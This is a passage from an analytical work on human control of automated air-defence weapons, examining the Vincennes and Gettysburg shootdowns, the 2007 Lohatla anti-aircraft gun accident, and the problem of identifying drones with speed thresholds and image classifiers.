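Statements also affect one another. Suppose a second statement labels any aircraft returning through an agreed corridor as friendly. This protects returning jets from the missile statement until somebody moves the corridor without updating the second statement. Ten statements that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible combinations, and a crew can rehearse only a few. Montgomery interviewed operators who did not trust Aegis to fire by itself, and she attributes much of their distrust to poor understanding of how the statements interact. The operators also knew that rough weather and coastlines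 can make a radar show false objects or miss real ones.

### From manual to automatic

Kahn and colleagues list the settings that the navy has described publicly:

| Setting | What the computer does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Shows each track and its data | Label the track, decide and fire |
| Identification statements | Send IFF queries in a chosen area, label tracks, remove false ones such as weather clutter | Decide and fire |
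| Auto SM | Picks out threatening tracks and alerts the crew | Order each engagement |
| Auto-Special | Fires at tracks that meet the set conditions | Stop the engagement if they object |

Despite its name, "Auto SM" is a semi-automatic setting; "SM" stands for Standard Missile. Auto-Special is the automatic mode. The crew can switch on the identification statements separately or together, so an officer may order a shot at a track that only the computer has labelled, as can also happen with Patriot.

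The officers Montgomery interviewed regarded the use of lethal force as the captain's decision. A captain can delegate some of that authority to the tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the combat information centre. Switching on Auto-Special amounts to approving shots in advance, so by the same logic that decision belongs to the captain.

The Fire Inhibit Switch, a keyed switch separate from the software, backs up this arrangement. When it is off, missiles cannot leave the ship's vertical launchers, even if the computer sends a launch command. Patriot commanders in 2003 tried to get the same protection by putting launchers on standby while automatic mode stayed on. The navy's practice is safer because the crew normally leaves automatic fire out of the doctrine statements as well, so turning the key does not by itself release a missile.

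The drawback of a human backstop is the time it takes. Montgomery opens with an invented scene in which a destroyer sails past a Chinese-held reef with the key turned off, and supersonic missiles hit it seconds after the alarm. A sea-skimming missile flying at three times the speed of sound arrives about 22 seconds after a ship's radar can first detect it. Montgomery concludes that relying on a human backstop grows more dangerous as missiles get faster. Neither *Vincennes* nor *Gettysburg* was in that position, though both crews thought they were short of time.

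### Iran Air Flight 655

In the summer of 1988 *Vincennes*, one of the first Aegis ships, was protecting merchant shipping in the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq War. Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on *Stark* the year before, and American intelligence had warned of an Iranian attack that weekend. On the morning of 3 July the cruiser was firing at Iranian gunboats when Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. The Iranian military also used that airfield, and American crews had heard that Iran was flying F-14 fighters from it. About seven minutes after take-off, *Vincennes* destroyed the Airbus with two missiles.

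The navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare the crew's reports with the ship's computer records. The Patriot investigators in 2003 had no such records from the battalion that killed Lieutenant White.

| | What the captain heard | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Height | About 7,800 feet and falling | About 12,000 feet and climbing |
| Speed | About 445 knots | About 380 knots |
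| IFF reply | A military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s | Mode III, which civilian aircraft use |

Fogarty's team thought the military code probably came from a military aircraft at the airfield. A sailor could aim the IFF equipment at a chosen spot, and he had probably left it aimed at the airfield after the airliner flew on. Somebody then announced an F-14, and from then on the crew fitted new information to that announcement. The inquiry called this "scenario fulfillment".

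The altitude data were accurate, but the display made them easy to misread. The large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to read a column of figures on a small readout and notice whether the number was rising. A rising altitude would have been the strongest evidence against an attack. The inquiry recommended putting altitude on the large screens.

Captain Will Rogers made the decision. He told his superior in the Gulf that he meant to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, and the superior agreed but asked him to warn it first. The Americans radioed warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies but got no answer. Rogers was still unsure when the aircraft came within 20 miles, so he waited, then turned the firing key when it was about ten miles away. He had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, more than three times as long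 as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian flight that was climbing. Aegis did show the climb, but the aircraft's Mode III reply did not prove that it was an airliner, because military aircraft can also answer in that mode, and people assigned the identity. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional writing, describes sailors labelling Flight 655 hostile by hand while other American ships had it as friendly, and suggests that automatic mode might have classified it correctly.

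That depends on which statement the crew would have written. Under the invented statement above, the airliner would have been safe, because it was 11,000 feet too high. But the *Vincennes* crew feared a fighter, and a statement written to stop fighters would need a much higher ceiling and could not rely on a straight-line prediction, since a fighter can turn. An airliner climbing through 12,000 feet at 380 knots without a friendly label would probably have met its conditions. Aegis would then have fired at 20 miles, about a minute and a half before Rogers did. If somebody had written and switched on an identification statement that labelled traffic in the civilian corridor as friendly, it would have prevented this.

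Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data, which is a more cautious claim than that automatic fire would have saved the airliner. His view is persuasive because the recorded climb and the Mode III reply were both evidence against an attacking F-14.

### *Gettysburg* and the two Hornets

The carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts entered the Red Sea on 14 December 2024 to defend shipping against the Houthis. The cruiser *Gettysburg* joined them four days later and, as the senior Aegis ship, directed air and missile defence for the strike group. On the evening of 21 December the carrier launched its first strike on Yemen, and the Houthis responded sooner than expected with cruise missiles and drones. American ships and aircraft spent hours shooting them down.

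By about 11:25 p.m. universal time (early on 22 December in the Red Sea), most of the carrier's aircraft had landed, but two F/A-18F Super Hornets were still on their way in. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) uses the navy's investigation to reconstruct the minutes that followed. *Gettysburg* detected two incoming tracks, and the anti-air warfare officer, the tactical action officer and the captain dealt with them. A minute later the crew announced by radio that they were "engaging" the first track, and fired an SM-2 in what the captain took to be self-defence. They fired at the second track about 40 seconds after that.

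The leading jet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots. Its crew had switched off the electronic warfare equipment to prepare for landing. They saw the launch and thought the missile was aimed at a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected, and the missile destroyed the jet. Both crew members survived without serious injury.

The second jet was five nautical miles behind, at about 5,000 feet. Its pilot had a hand ready to eject and told the weapons officer to give it "one more second", according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. He lit the afterburners, the missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Air Force Times reports that *Gettysburg* also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

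None of these accounts gives the firing mode. The navy released its findings in December 2025, heavily redacted, and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) describes the *Gettysburg* report as the most redacted of the four released that day. But the investigators treated the launch as the captain's decision and judged it "neither reasonable nor prudent", which would make little sense if Auto-Special had fired the missiles. It is less clear whether Auto SM drew the captain's attention to the jets or his sailors selected them manually.

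### Why the jets looked like missiles

Besides IFF, two other systems should have identified the jets to *Gettysburg* as friendly. Ships and aircraft report their positions and identities over Link 16, a data network. Cooperative Engagement Capability merges the radar data of several ships and aircraft into one picture. All three systems had caused problems before that night.

According to Shukla, the ship had averaged 11 IFF failures a day over the previous week. Five more occurred in the five hours before the shooting, and nobody reported them up the chain of command, although standing orders required a working IFF system. Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. Even when IFF was running, it sometimes displayed old data or failed to match a reply to the right track. The War Zone reports that the sailors on duty did not know IFF was not working.

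Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives more detail on the software in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote before the navy released its findings and relied partly on unnamed insiders, so his account calls for more caution. He writes that the Aegis software arrived with undisclosed faults that could delay IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and reports from the electronic warfare operators, who recognise aircraft by their radar signals. He also writes that Cooperative Engagement Capability was down and that the ship had not reported it.

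If Eyer is right, a machine safeguard failed too. Before launching a missile, Aegis automatically sends an IFF query and blocks the shot if the target gives a valid friendly reply. A broken IFF system produces no reply, just as a hostile missile does, so the fault that hid the jets' identity also removed the last check against firing at them.

Then the ship had to land a helicopter. Cruisers reduce their radar coverage during landings to protect the helicopter, and *Gettysburg* restored full coverage only shortly before she fired. Eyer writes that one operator had received a valid IFF reply from the first jet before the landing. When the radar picked up the jet again, somebody labelled it an incoming missile. The helicopter's crew were still close by, wearing night-vision goggles, when the first SM-2 launched without warning and dazzled them.

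The captain had little information that could contradict that label. His crew had a couple of printed slides from the strike briefing, which did not include the plan for the defending fighters. Late in the evening, the strike group reassigned some of the returning strike jets to defend the fleet, which surprised the captain enough that he called his superiors. Sailors on *Gettysburg* believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. In the 45 days before the shooting, *Gettysburg* had spent only seven with the other ships.

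### What silence was worth

The effect of an unreliable IFF system can be worked out. Let *m* be the probability that an unlabelled track is a missile before the ship sends a query, and let *s* be the share of friendly jets that fail to show a reply. Missiles never reply. When the answer is silence, the probability that the track is a missile becomes

*m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*).

| Friendly jets that show no reply | Missile and jet equally likely beforehand | One such track in ten is a missile |
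|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 92% |
| 20% | 83% | 36% |
| 50% | 67% | 18% |
| All of them | 50% | 10% |

These percentages are illustrations, since nobody has published how often *Gettysburg* failed to receive a reply. An officer who thinks IFF is working reads the top row. If half the replies are getting lost, the third row applies, and a track that looks 92% certain to be a missile is probably a jet. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. The belief that every friendly aircraft was already on deck had a similar effect, because it raised the captain's estimate of *m* before anybody sent a query.

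Firing might still have been rational. If a wrong shot kills two airmen and a missile kills 37 sailors, as on *Stark*, the weighing of harms used for Patriot favours firing once the chance of a missile exceeds 2 / 39, or about 5%. Every figure in the table is above that threshold.

But the captain could also have waited and asked the carrier whose aircraft these were. A jet at 300 knots takes two minutes to cover ten nautical miles. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators found sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. The jets were also slow and high for cruise missiles, which usually stay close to the sea. In 2003 a Patriot battery held its fire on a second Hornet because its officers stopped to check the flight data. The published accounts give the jets'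 actual heights and speeds, though, and *Gettysburg*'s screens may have shown something else.

### Five minutes without an order

The strike group used a practice called command by negation, under which *Gettysburg*'s captain could fire on his own judgement unless a superior told him not to. The admiral in charge, or the battle watch captain standing in for him on the carrier, was a human on the loop supervising another human. He listened to the announced engagements and could cancel any he thought wrong.

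The battle watch captain did nothing for almost five minutes. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where *Gettysburg* had announced a missile. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread among the staff that this might be friendly fire, the navy's code word for which is "bittersweet", but no order followed to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. Eyer writes that a woman on the carrier broadcast that the first jet was friendly, but didn't repeat it forcefully enough to get through. According to The War Zone, some calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored.

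Most of the five minutes came too late to save either jet. *Gettysburg* announced the first engagement as she launched, and fired the second missile about 40 seconds later. To prevent the second launch, somebody on the carrier had to hear the announcement, realise it was wrong and get through on a busy circuit in that time. The investigators thought the admiral should have done so. It was possible, but a lot to expect of people who had been defending the ships for hours and had no reason to doubt the cruiser in charge of air defence. The rest of the five minutes mattered mainly for the third Super Hornet, which *Gettysburg* was tracking as a target, and for anyone else in the air.

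Command by negation suits a group whose members all see the same picture. Shukla argues that the known faults in IFF and Link 16 called for tighter control from above. That seems right, but the strike group's commanders could not have seen the need for it unless someone told them about the faults.

### The captain's approval and the quality of the data

People conclude from these shootings that human approval does not prevent errors. They also draw a lesson that is kinder to the crews, which is that bad machine data make human errors likely.

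Both shootings support the modest form of the first lesson. Captain Rogers had good data, the firing key, a superior's advice and more than three minutes, and he still fired at an airliner. But two failures can't show how often approval works. The navy does not publish the shots that captains refused, and *Gettysburg* did not fire at the third jet. The record shows that human approval can fail even with an accurate display, but not that it adds nothing.

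Bad data explain the *Gettysburg* shooting much better than the *Vincennes* shooting. Navy officials said that the problem between IFF and Aegis affected ships across the fleet, and that the service had spent over $55 million since the *Gettysburg* shooting to correct deficiencies in Aegis. Eyer's own account contradicts his claim that the faults made the engagement "inevitable". He describes one operator who had a valid IFF reply and another who had recognised the jet from its radar signals. The second operator reported it by pressing a button, but the software delayed the report and he did not say it aloud. Either operator could have stopped the shot by speaking up.

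The navy's official explanation emphasises human failures instead. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training, the failure of sailors on the cruiser to challenge the decision forcefully, and poor cohesion in the strike group. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. Eyer had predicted that the navy would find it easier to blame one captain than to explain faulty equipment to the public. The full findings are fairer because they list the equipment faults and assign blame to people at several levels, but most readers will have seen the summary.

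Both captains approved firing at an aircraft that somebody below them had wrongly identified. On *Vincennes* a sailor reported an F-14's code, and on *Gettysburg* somebody labelled a newly detected track as a missile. Each captain was then deciding whether to shoot at an attacker, and the answer to that is usually yes. To catch this kind of mistake, a captain has to ask how anyone knows that it is an attacker. To answer, a sailor would have had to recheck the altitude on *Vincennes*, or whether the IFF system was working on *Gettysburg*.

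### Aegis and Patriot crews

Kahn and colleagues compared Aegis and Patriot because the machines are so alike that differences in use must come largely from the organisations. They contrast the army's preference for automatic engagement and fast reactions with the navy's practice of assigning several qualified sailors to identify each track. A 1991 navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction and advises sending aircraft to look at a contact that does not answer. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the army's habits favoured the system and the navy's favoured the human.

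Of the two Aegis shootings, only *Vincennes* fits this contrast well. Her crew trusted their own interpretation over the computer's figures, roughly the opposite of the Patriot crew's mistake with the Tornado. Kahn and colleagues published in November 2024, a month before *Gettysburg* fired on the Hornets. According to Breaking Defense, the navy's investigators then found that sailors at all levels had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This is automation bias, which Hawley and others found in Patriot crews and which the navy was supposed to train against.

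The 1991 manual helps explain how this could happen, because it also advises that if time is short and no correct IFF reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This gives people a fixed rule to follow, much as a doctrine statement does for Aegis. The *Gettysburg* crew acted much as the manual prescribes, on the false assumption that their IFF was working. A sailor who is sceptical of automatic fire can still take a blank IFF display as a fact about the aircraft, rather than a possible fault in the ship's own equipment.

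The contrast still holds in one respect, since the navy leaves each shot to the captain and nothing in the published findings suggests that *Gettysburg* departed from this. The sceptical training now looks a much weaker explanation, at least for this ship. Eyer writes that *Gettysburg* performed poorly in training before the deployment and that the navy certified her anyway because it had too few cruisers. Other figures show that she also had little practice with the group she was defending. Over the first three months she was with the strike group on only 23% of its flying days, and an officer on the group's staff said he would have liked a joint exercise "longer than two days".

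One ship's record is weak evidence about the whole navy. More than 30 American surface ships had taken part in the fighting, and the Houthis had tried to attack the navy more than 200 times since October 2023. If each attempt had led to one engagement, the two friendly jets would make up about 1% of the total, against 18% for Patriot in 2003. The navy's share would be higher if many of the attacks drew no fire, and the numbers of friendly flights also differed. Still, the comparison suggests that Aegis crews are less prone to friendly fire than the Patriot crews of 2003 were.

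Kahn and colleagues had already acknowledged that training crews to be sceptical can fail under extreme stress, but the failure in the *Gettysburg* case had less to do with stress. The captain's crew could not doubt data they did not know were bad, and the sailors who had seen the faults had not told the people who needed to know. The navy has since started 15 training initiatives for surface crews, and officials have said the software faults are still being corrected.

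## The Lohatla gun accident of 2007

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun in South Africa killed nine soldiers. Unlike in the shootings described so far, no computer or person had chosen the victims as a target, even by mistake. A military inquiry traced the accident to a broken part in the mechanism that turns the gun. Foreign news sites called the weapon a robot, and writers on autonomous weapons still mention the accident despite the inquiry's finding.

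Everyone killed belonged to 10 Air Defence Artillery Regiment, according to the South African Department of Defence's *Defence on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). They were training at Lohatla, an army range in the Northern Cape, with the Oerlikon GDF-005, a Swiss-designed, twin-barrelled 35 mm gun that the South African army calls the Mark V.

### How the crew aims the gun

A crew can aim the GDF-005 by hand, or use its motors while a gunner follows the target through a computerised sight. Against aircraft, a separate radar trailer can also steer the gun by remote control. The mount can turn through a full circle because aircraft may come from any side.

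The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament the fullest official account four days after the accident, in a statement published as *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). He described two firing modes. In "electric" mode, the barrels move within safety boundaries that the crew has set in the computer. In "manual" mode, the crew points the gun at its target and clamps the barrel in place. The crews had set all the guns to manual that day and were firing only at ground targets, 1.5 to 2 km away. They therefore aimed the guns as well as firing them, unlike the crew of a Phalanx in its "manual" mode.

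### The burst along the line

Eight guns, each with a crew of four, stood 20 metres apart in a line facing north. The army had chosen this layout for teaching. Two days earlier, another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of its eight guns in the same exercise without trouble, but this battery was using live ammunition for the first time.

Soon after firing began, the gun at the right-hand end of the line stopped working. Technicians repaired it while the others kept firing, which Lekota called a normal drill. When its gunners started again, the gun swung all the way to the left and fired a burst down the line. The shells hit the next gun and killed or injured people at all the guns beyond it. Nearly all the casualties were hit from the right, and the survivors' worst injuries were lost right hands and right legs, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed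 technical repairs* (2007).

The layout made the burst far deadlier. The other seven guns were all in the same direction from the gun at the end, the furthest 140 metres away. A shell leaving the barrel at 1,175 metres per second covers that distance in 0.12 seconds. The seven crews had 28 members, and the burst killed or wounded 24 people.

The army explained in the Mail & Guardian's *Dept of Defence to probe deadly training accident* (2007) that an early report of ten dead was wrong. The reported number of wounded was 11 in the next day's newspapers, 14 in much of the later coverage and 15 in Lekota's statement. Fifteen is probably right, because press reports of the inquiry's findings also used it.

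### How long the gun fired

The first newspaper account describes a much longer burst than the official one. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) reported that the gun spun through 360 degrees and emptied two 250-round magazines, and that a female officer tried and failed to shut it down because "the computer gremlin had taken over". *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives a burst of eight shells.

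One barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, or one every 0.11 seconds, which makes it possible to check these accounts:

| Account | Shells | Reported duration | Time one barrel needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosken and colleagues | Two magazines of 250 | None given | 27 s for each magazine |
| Lekota | 15 to 20 | Under a second | 1.5 to 2.1 s |
| Mail & Guardian, on the same speech | 15 to 20 | An eighth of a second | 1.5 to 2.1 s |
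| Engelbrecht | 8 | 2 s | 0.8 s |

One barrel can fire one or two shells in an eighth of a second. Firing fifteen to twenty shells in under a second would take both barrels, but Lekota said that only one had fired. If he was right about the barrel and the number of shells, the burst lasted about one and a half to two seconds.

Nobody standing nearby could have stopped the burst. The gunner might have cut it short by releasing the trigger, but it is unclear whether the gunner was still pressing the trigger or the gun was firing by itself.

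The officer's attempt to stop the gun comes from the longer version, which would have given her almost half a minute to act. Hosken and colleagues also wrote that she went forward to help clear the jam, which may well be true, since there was a stoppage before the burst. But the longer version has the gun firing hundreds of shells in a full circle, which would have hit people from every side, and the injuries came from the right. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) combined the two versions, so that the officer risked her life trying to stop a burst that lasted an eighth of a second.

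### How it became a robot

On the day of the accident, an army spokesman said he assumed there had been a mechanical problem. He said the gun was "computerised", had jammed, and had opened fire uncontrollably after some sort of explosion. Other reports suggested a computer error, and the defence analyst Helmoed-Römer Heitman warned that, if so, nobody might ever find the reason.

The best-informed supporter of the software theory was Richard Young, an electronics engineer whose company had worked on two upgrades of the army's air-defence guns in the mid-1990s. He told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during firing trials. Testers had put a steel pole on each side of the gun, with a rope between them, to stop it swinging, but it knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that Oerlikon, the manufacturer, had warned that the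 Mark V was not designed for fully automatic control. He said South Africa had automated its guns anyway, and that an arms embargo had kept Oerlikon from taking part.

Young's evidence about the trials is first-hand and worrying, but the trials took place more than ten years before the accident. His account of Oerlikon's warning is second-hand. Oerlikon's local agent did not respond to ITWeb's questions, so the public record has no answer from the manufacturer on this point.

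The story changed as it spread. Young had said that the army's upgrade automated the guns. Engadget's *Software glitch investigated as possible cause of deadly robot cannon incident* (2007) turned this into a claim that the gun had been under fully automatic control when it killed the soldiers, although Lekota had told parliament two days earlier that all the guns were on manual. The American news programme Democracy Now! then ran the headline *Robotic Gun Kills Nine South African Soldiers* (2007).

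Within a week, Jim O'Halloran, an editor of the reference book *Jane's Land-Based Air Defence*, said a software glitch was unlikely to be the cause. He suggested that a shell stuck in the breech could have gone off and ignited the ammunition in the canisters, sending the turret spinning. He called the accident "a simple mechanical failure" and said the gun was "not a robot gone out of control", according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007). He was right that the fault was mechanical, though the inquiry blamed a different part.

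The account that blames a robot gun has persisted. *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Africa* (2025), a journal article, includes the accident in its discussion of automated weapons and mentions the belief that software was to blame. It cites two 2007 articles for the casualties, both published before the inquiry had reported.

### What the inquiry found

The chief of the army appointed a retired major general, Johan Jooste, to lead the military board of inquiry. The board was to establish the cause, any criminal or civil liability, and how to prevent another accident, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Investigation into military accident under way* (2007). A technical committee led by independent engineers and scientists worked for the board. Kirsten (2008), in the conference poster *Accident investigation*, says the committee's job was to investigate a failure that a separate review board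 had already identified.

Lekota announced the main findings on 25 January 2008 (Semono 2008, *Lekota*). On gun 124, the connection had broken between the "hand-motor actuator" selector lever and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side. The lever's name suggests that it switches the gearbox between hand and motor drive, in which case a break could leave the gun connected to the wrong drive, or to neither.

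The committee also learned that a pin had failed on a gun of this type in another country. The manufacturer had not told South Africa about that failure or explained how to correct the fault and maintain the part. Lekota would not name the manufacturer, though it was presumably Oerlikon. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins.

A broken pin cannot be the whole explanation. If the ten guns with sheared pins were spread at random among the 48, a group of eight would have had an 87% chance of including at least one. Unless all the pins had broken very recently, crews had probably been firing such guns without killing anyone. The clamp is an obvious candidate for what else went wrong with gun 124, because it was supposed to stop the barrel moving sideways whatever happened in the gearbox. The published findings do not cover why the clamp failed to hold or whether anyone had refastened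 it after the repair.

They also do not establish what turned the gun. The motor could have done it if the broken connection left it engaged. Recoil could also have done it, because each barrel sits to one side of the pivot and firing only the left one would push the mount round to the left. Lekota did not specify which barrel had fired.

The army stopped firing all its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause, according to a parliamentary reply on People's Assembly, a website that tracks South African politicians. The board recommended inspecting and repairing the guns before any further training, redesigning them for safer handling, and testing them again before the army took them back.

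### Negligence and the unpublished report

The police, like the board, concluded that the cause was mechanical and nobody had been negligent. In Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007), Pikkie Greeff, acting national secretary of the soldiers' union, said that the police finding confirmed the union's concern about the guns' age and maintenance and implied that the Defence Department was legally liable. The guns had been in service since 1991. Ten of them had sheared pins, so the army's maintenance had evidently missed the fault, even if the manufacturer had never told the army what to look for.

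Young also changed his criticism. In October 2007 he had blamed both software and missing safeguards. In January 2008 he told Engelbrecht he was sure there had been negligence, because his information suggested that the gun lacked end-stops, the physical barriers that keep a gun from turning beyond a chosen arc. His point about safeguards still holds after the board's finding, because a gun with a broken pin would have needed something else to stop it turning.

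The board's full report could have settled this, but the Defence Department did not publish it. In the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008), a ministry spokesman said that officials had discussed it with the families but would probably not release all of it. The opposition politician Pieter Groenewald objected that Lekota had promised parliament transparency. A later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, confirmed to parliament that the report was complete and said that the head of the defence force would tell her the findings in person if she asked, because of the "sensitivity" of the accident.

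The board's conclusion, the number of defective guns and the main recommendations are therefore public, but the engineering evidence is not. The conclusion is still much better supported than the software theory, because investigators examined the guns and found the same kind of damage in ten of them.

### A wrong target or no target

At Lohatla, the gunners had aimed at something on the ground, and the barrel swung away from it. The gun was not using a rule to choose targets, so the accident differed from the kind people usually worry about with automatic weapons, in which a firing rule works as written but leads the weapon to fire at the wrong target. That is probably what happened when Phalanx fired at a falling drone in 1989. Engineers can look for such mistakes by testing, for example, whether the rule would make the weapon fire at something with an airliner's speed and course, but no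 such test would have predicted the Lohatla accident.

This would still be true if Young had been right about the software. He suspected the programs that control the gun's aim and drive its motors. A fault there could have turned the barrel towards the other crews without the computer classifying them as a threat. "Computer error" can mean either an aiming fault or a wrong classification, and much of the early coverage did not distinguish them.

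The accident also differed from ordinary friendly fire. In 1982, Argentine gunners using earlier versions of this Oerlikon gun shot down two of their own aircraft over the Falklands, killing both pilots, but those guns hit what their crews were shooting at. At Lohatla, a broken machine determined where the shells went, but the gunners chose when to fire, so the nine deaths do not count as deaths from automatic fire.

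An override would not have helped much either. A hold-fire order works only if the gun still responds to its controls, and a gun that has broken loose may not. Such a gun needs a safeguard that works without an order, and preferably without the parts most likely to break.

### Stops and cut-outs

An end-stop on the gun's turning ring would probably have saved everyone. If the targets were spread over 300 metres at a range of 1,500 metres, the gun would have needed an arc of about 11 degrees to cover them, but it had to turn almost 90 degrees to hit the other crews. Even with a stop at 45 degrees, the shells would have missed the next gun by 14 metres. The stop has to be strong, though, because the trial gun knocked down two steel poles.

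A firing cut-out disconnects the trigger when the barrel leaves the permitted arc. If gun 124 took a second to turn 90 degrees and fired throughout, a cut-out set at 10 degrees would have stopped it after 0.11 seconds, or about one shell. If it began firing only after turning, the cut-out would have prevented any shots. A cut-out would not prevent the failure O'Halloran suggested, in which exploding ammunition makes the gun fire without the trigger. Young said end-stops would also have disconnected the electrical and hydraulic systems, which combines the two protections.

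The computerised boundaries that Lekota described were no substitute. They applied only in electric mode, and a software boundary presumably works by stopping the motors, which is little use if something else is turning the gun.

Changes to the drill would also have helped. The army could have placed the guns so that no gun could swing round and point at another crew, or moved the neighbouring crews out of the way until a repaired gun had fired a few test shots.

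It is still unclear whether gun 124 had end-stops. Young thought they were missing. In Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, Groenewald said the gun also has "static safety pins" that limit where it can fire, and that many questions about what went wrong remained unanswered. If someone left out the stops or pins, the army's safety drill was at fault, but if they were in place and broke, the gun needed stronger ones.

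## Drone defences: when fixed thresholds stop working

Speed and course tests like those of Phalanx suit missiles but work badly against drones. A Shahed, the Iranian-designed propeller drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, flies at less than 200 km/h (55 metres per second), according to the Ukrainian newspaper Kyiv Post. Many light aircraft cruise at about that speed. Quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, fly about as fast as birds. They can hover or change direction at any moment, so their course is a poor guide to where they are going.

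### Lowering the speed limit

Radar can also measure size. Engineers express it as *radar cross-section*, an area in square metres that describes how strongly an object reflects radio signals. The figures below are round numbers for illustration, since the real values change with the object's angle to the radar.

| Object | Speed | Radar cross-section |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile | 250 m/s | 0.1 m² |
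| Propeller attack drone | 50 m/s | 0.1 m² |
| Two-seat light aircraft | 55 m/s | 2 m² |
| Quadcopter | 15 m/s | 0.01 m² |
| Gull | 15 m/s | 0.01 m² |

Suppose that in one week a base's radar records 1,120 objects coming towards it. A hundred are hostile: 10 missiles, 40 attack drones and 50 quadcopters. The others are 20 light aircraft and 1,000 birds. All the quadcopters fly faster than 10 metres per second, and 20 of them faster than 18. Of the birds, 900 exceed the lower speed and 100 the higher one. If the only test is a minimum speed, the results are:

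| Minimum speed | Hostile objects missed (of 100) | Light aircraft that qualify (of 20) | Birds that qualify (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 m/s | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 18 m/s | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 m/s | 0 | 20 | 900 |

Any minimum speed low enough to include the attack drones also includes every light aircraft, and at the lowest limit nine in ten objects that meet it are harmless. A maximum speed would not separate the two either, because a moderate wind changes their speeds by more than the difference between them.

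Adding a size limit of 0.5 m² would exclude all the light aircraft in this example, so written rules can still help. But it would exclude none of the birds, and some drones are as big as light aircraft. Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) describes a gun whose maker says it can attack drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, for years the American weight limit for a two-seat light-sport aircraft.

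Small objects also show up late. A radar's detection range grows with the fourth root of the object's cross-section, so a radar that detects the light aircraft at 20 km detects the quadcopter at about 5.3 km. At 15 metres per second, the quadcopter needs almost six minutes to arrive. That is far longer than a Phalanx crew has, and the defenders' difficulty is identifying the object. If trees or buildings hide the drone, they lose that time as well. Military Times' *Marines train to shoot down combat drones with standard weapons* (2026) describes Marines practising on drones that can exceed 90 mph, sometimes from only 20 metres away, a distance such a drone covers in half a second.

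Friendly drones add to the confusion. Lieutenant Colonel Robert Barclay, a Marine air-defence adviser, said in 2024 that the Marines had no good way to tell friendly drones from hostile ones, according to The War Zone's *Every Marine A Drone Defender Under Three Part Counter-UAS Plan*. Another Marine officer said that about 40% of the drones Israel was taking down were its own. If this second-hand figure is right, the share is more than twice Patriot's 18% in 2003. Armies can tolerate many such mistakes with friendly drones because nobody is aboard, but they cannot tolerate as many with the 20 light aircraft.

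### Cameras and trained software

Designers have responded by adding other sensors. A radar finds the object and points a camera at it, often an infrared camera as well, and software labels the image. Some systems also detect the radio link between a drone and its pilot. *Sensor fusion* combines these readings into one track. Because the sensors fail in different conditions, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two Patriot radars misled by the same interference. But a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable needs no radio link, and cameras work poorly in fog.

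The software that labels the picture is usually an *image classifier*, which engineers train on labelled pictures instead of writing a rule. Training adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its labels match the correct ones. The classifier gives each new picture a score, perhaps 0.97 for "drone", that no engineer can work out by hand. The system still uses a threshold, treating the object as a target if the score is high enough.

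Suppose that, in the invented week, the radar uses the lowest speed limit and passes everything that qualifies to a classifier, which recognises 95% of the hostile objects and mistakes 2% of the harmless ones for drones. The classifier would pick out 95 of the 100 hostile objects and about 18 of the 920 harmless ones. No speed limit in the table separates the two groups nearly as well. But if the classifier mistakes aircraft for drones as often as it does birds, it will label a light aircraft as a drone once every two and a half weeks on average.

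Testers can check a written rule more thoroughly than a classifier, because they can work through the rule's conditions one by one. No two pictures from the field are the same, so testers have to estimate a classifier's error rate from a sample. If it makes no mistakes on *n* independent pictures, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*, because the chance of no mistakes at error rate *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

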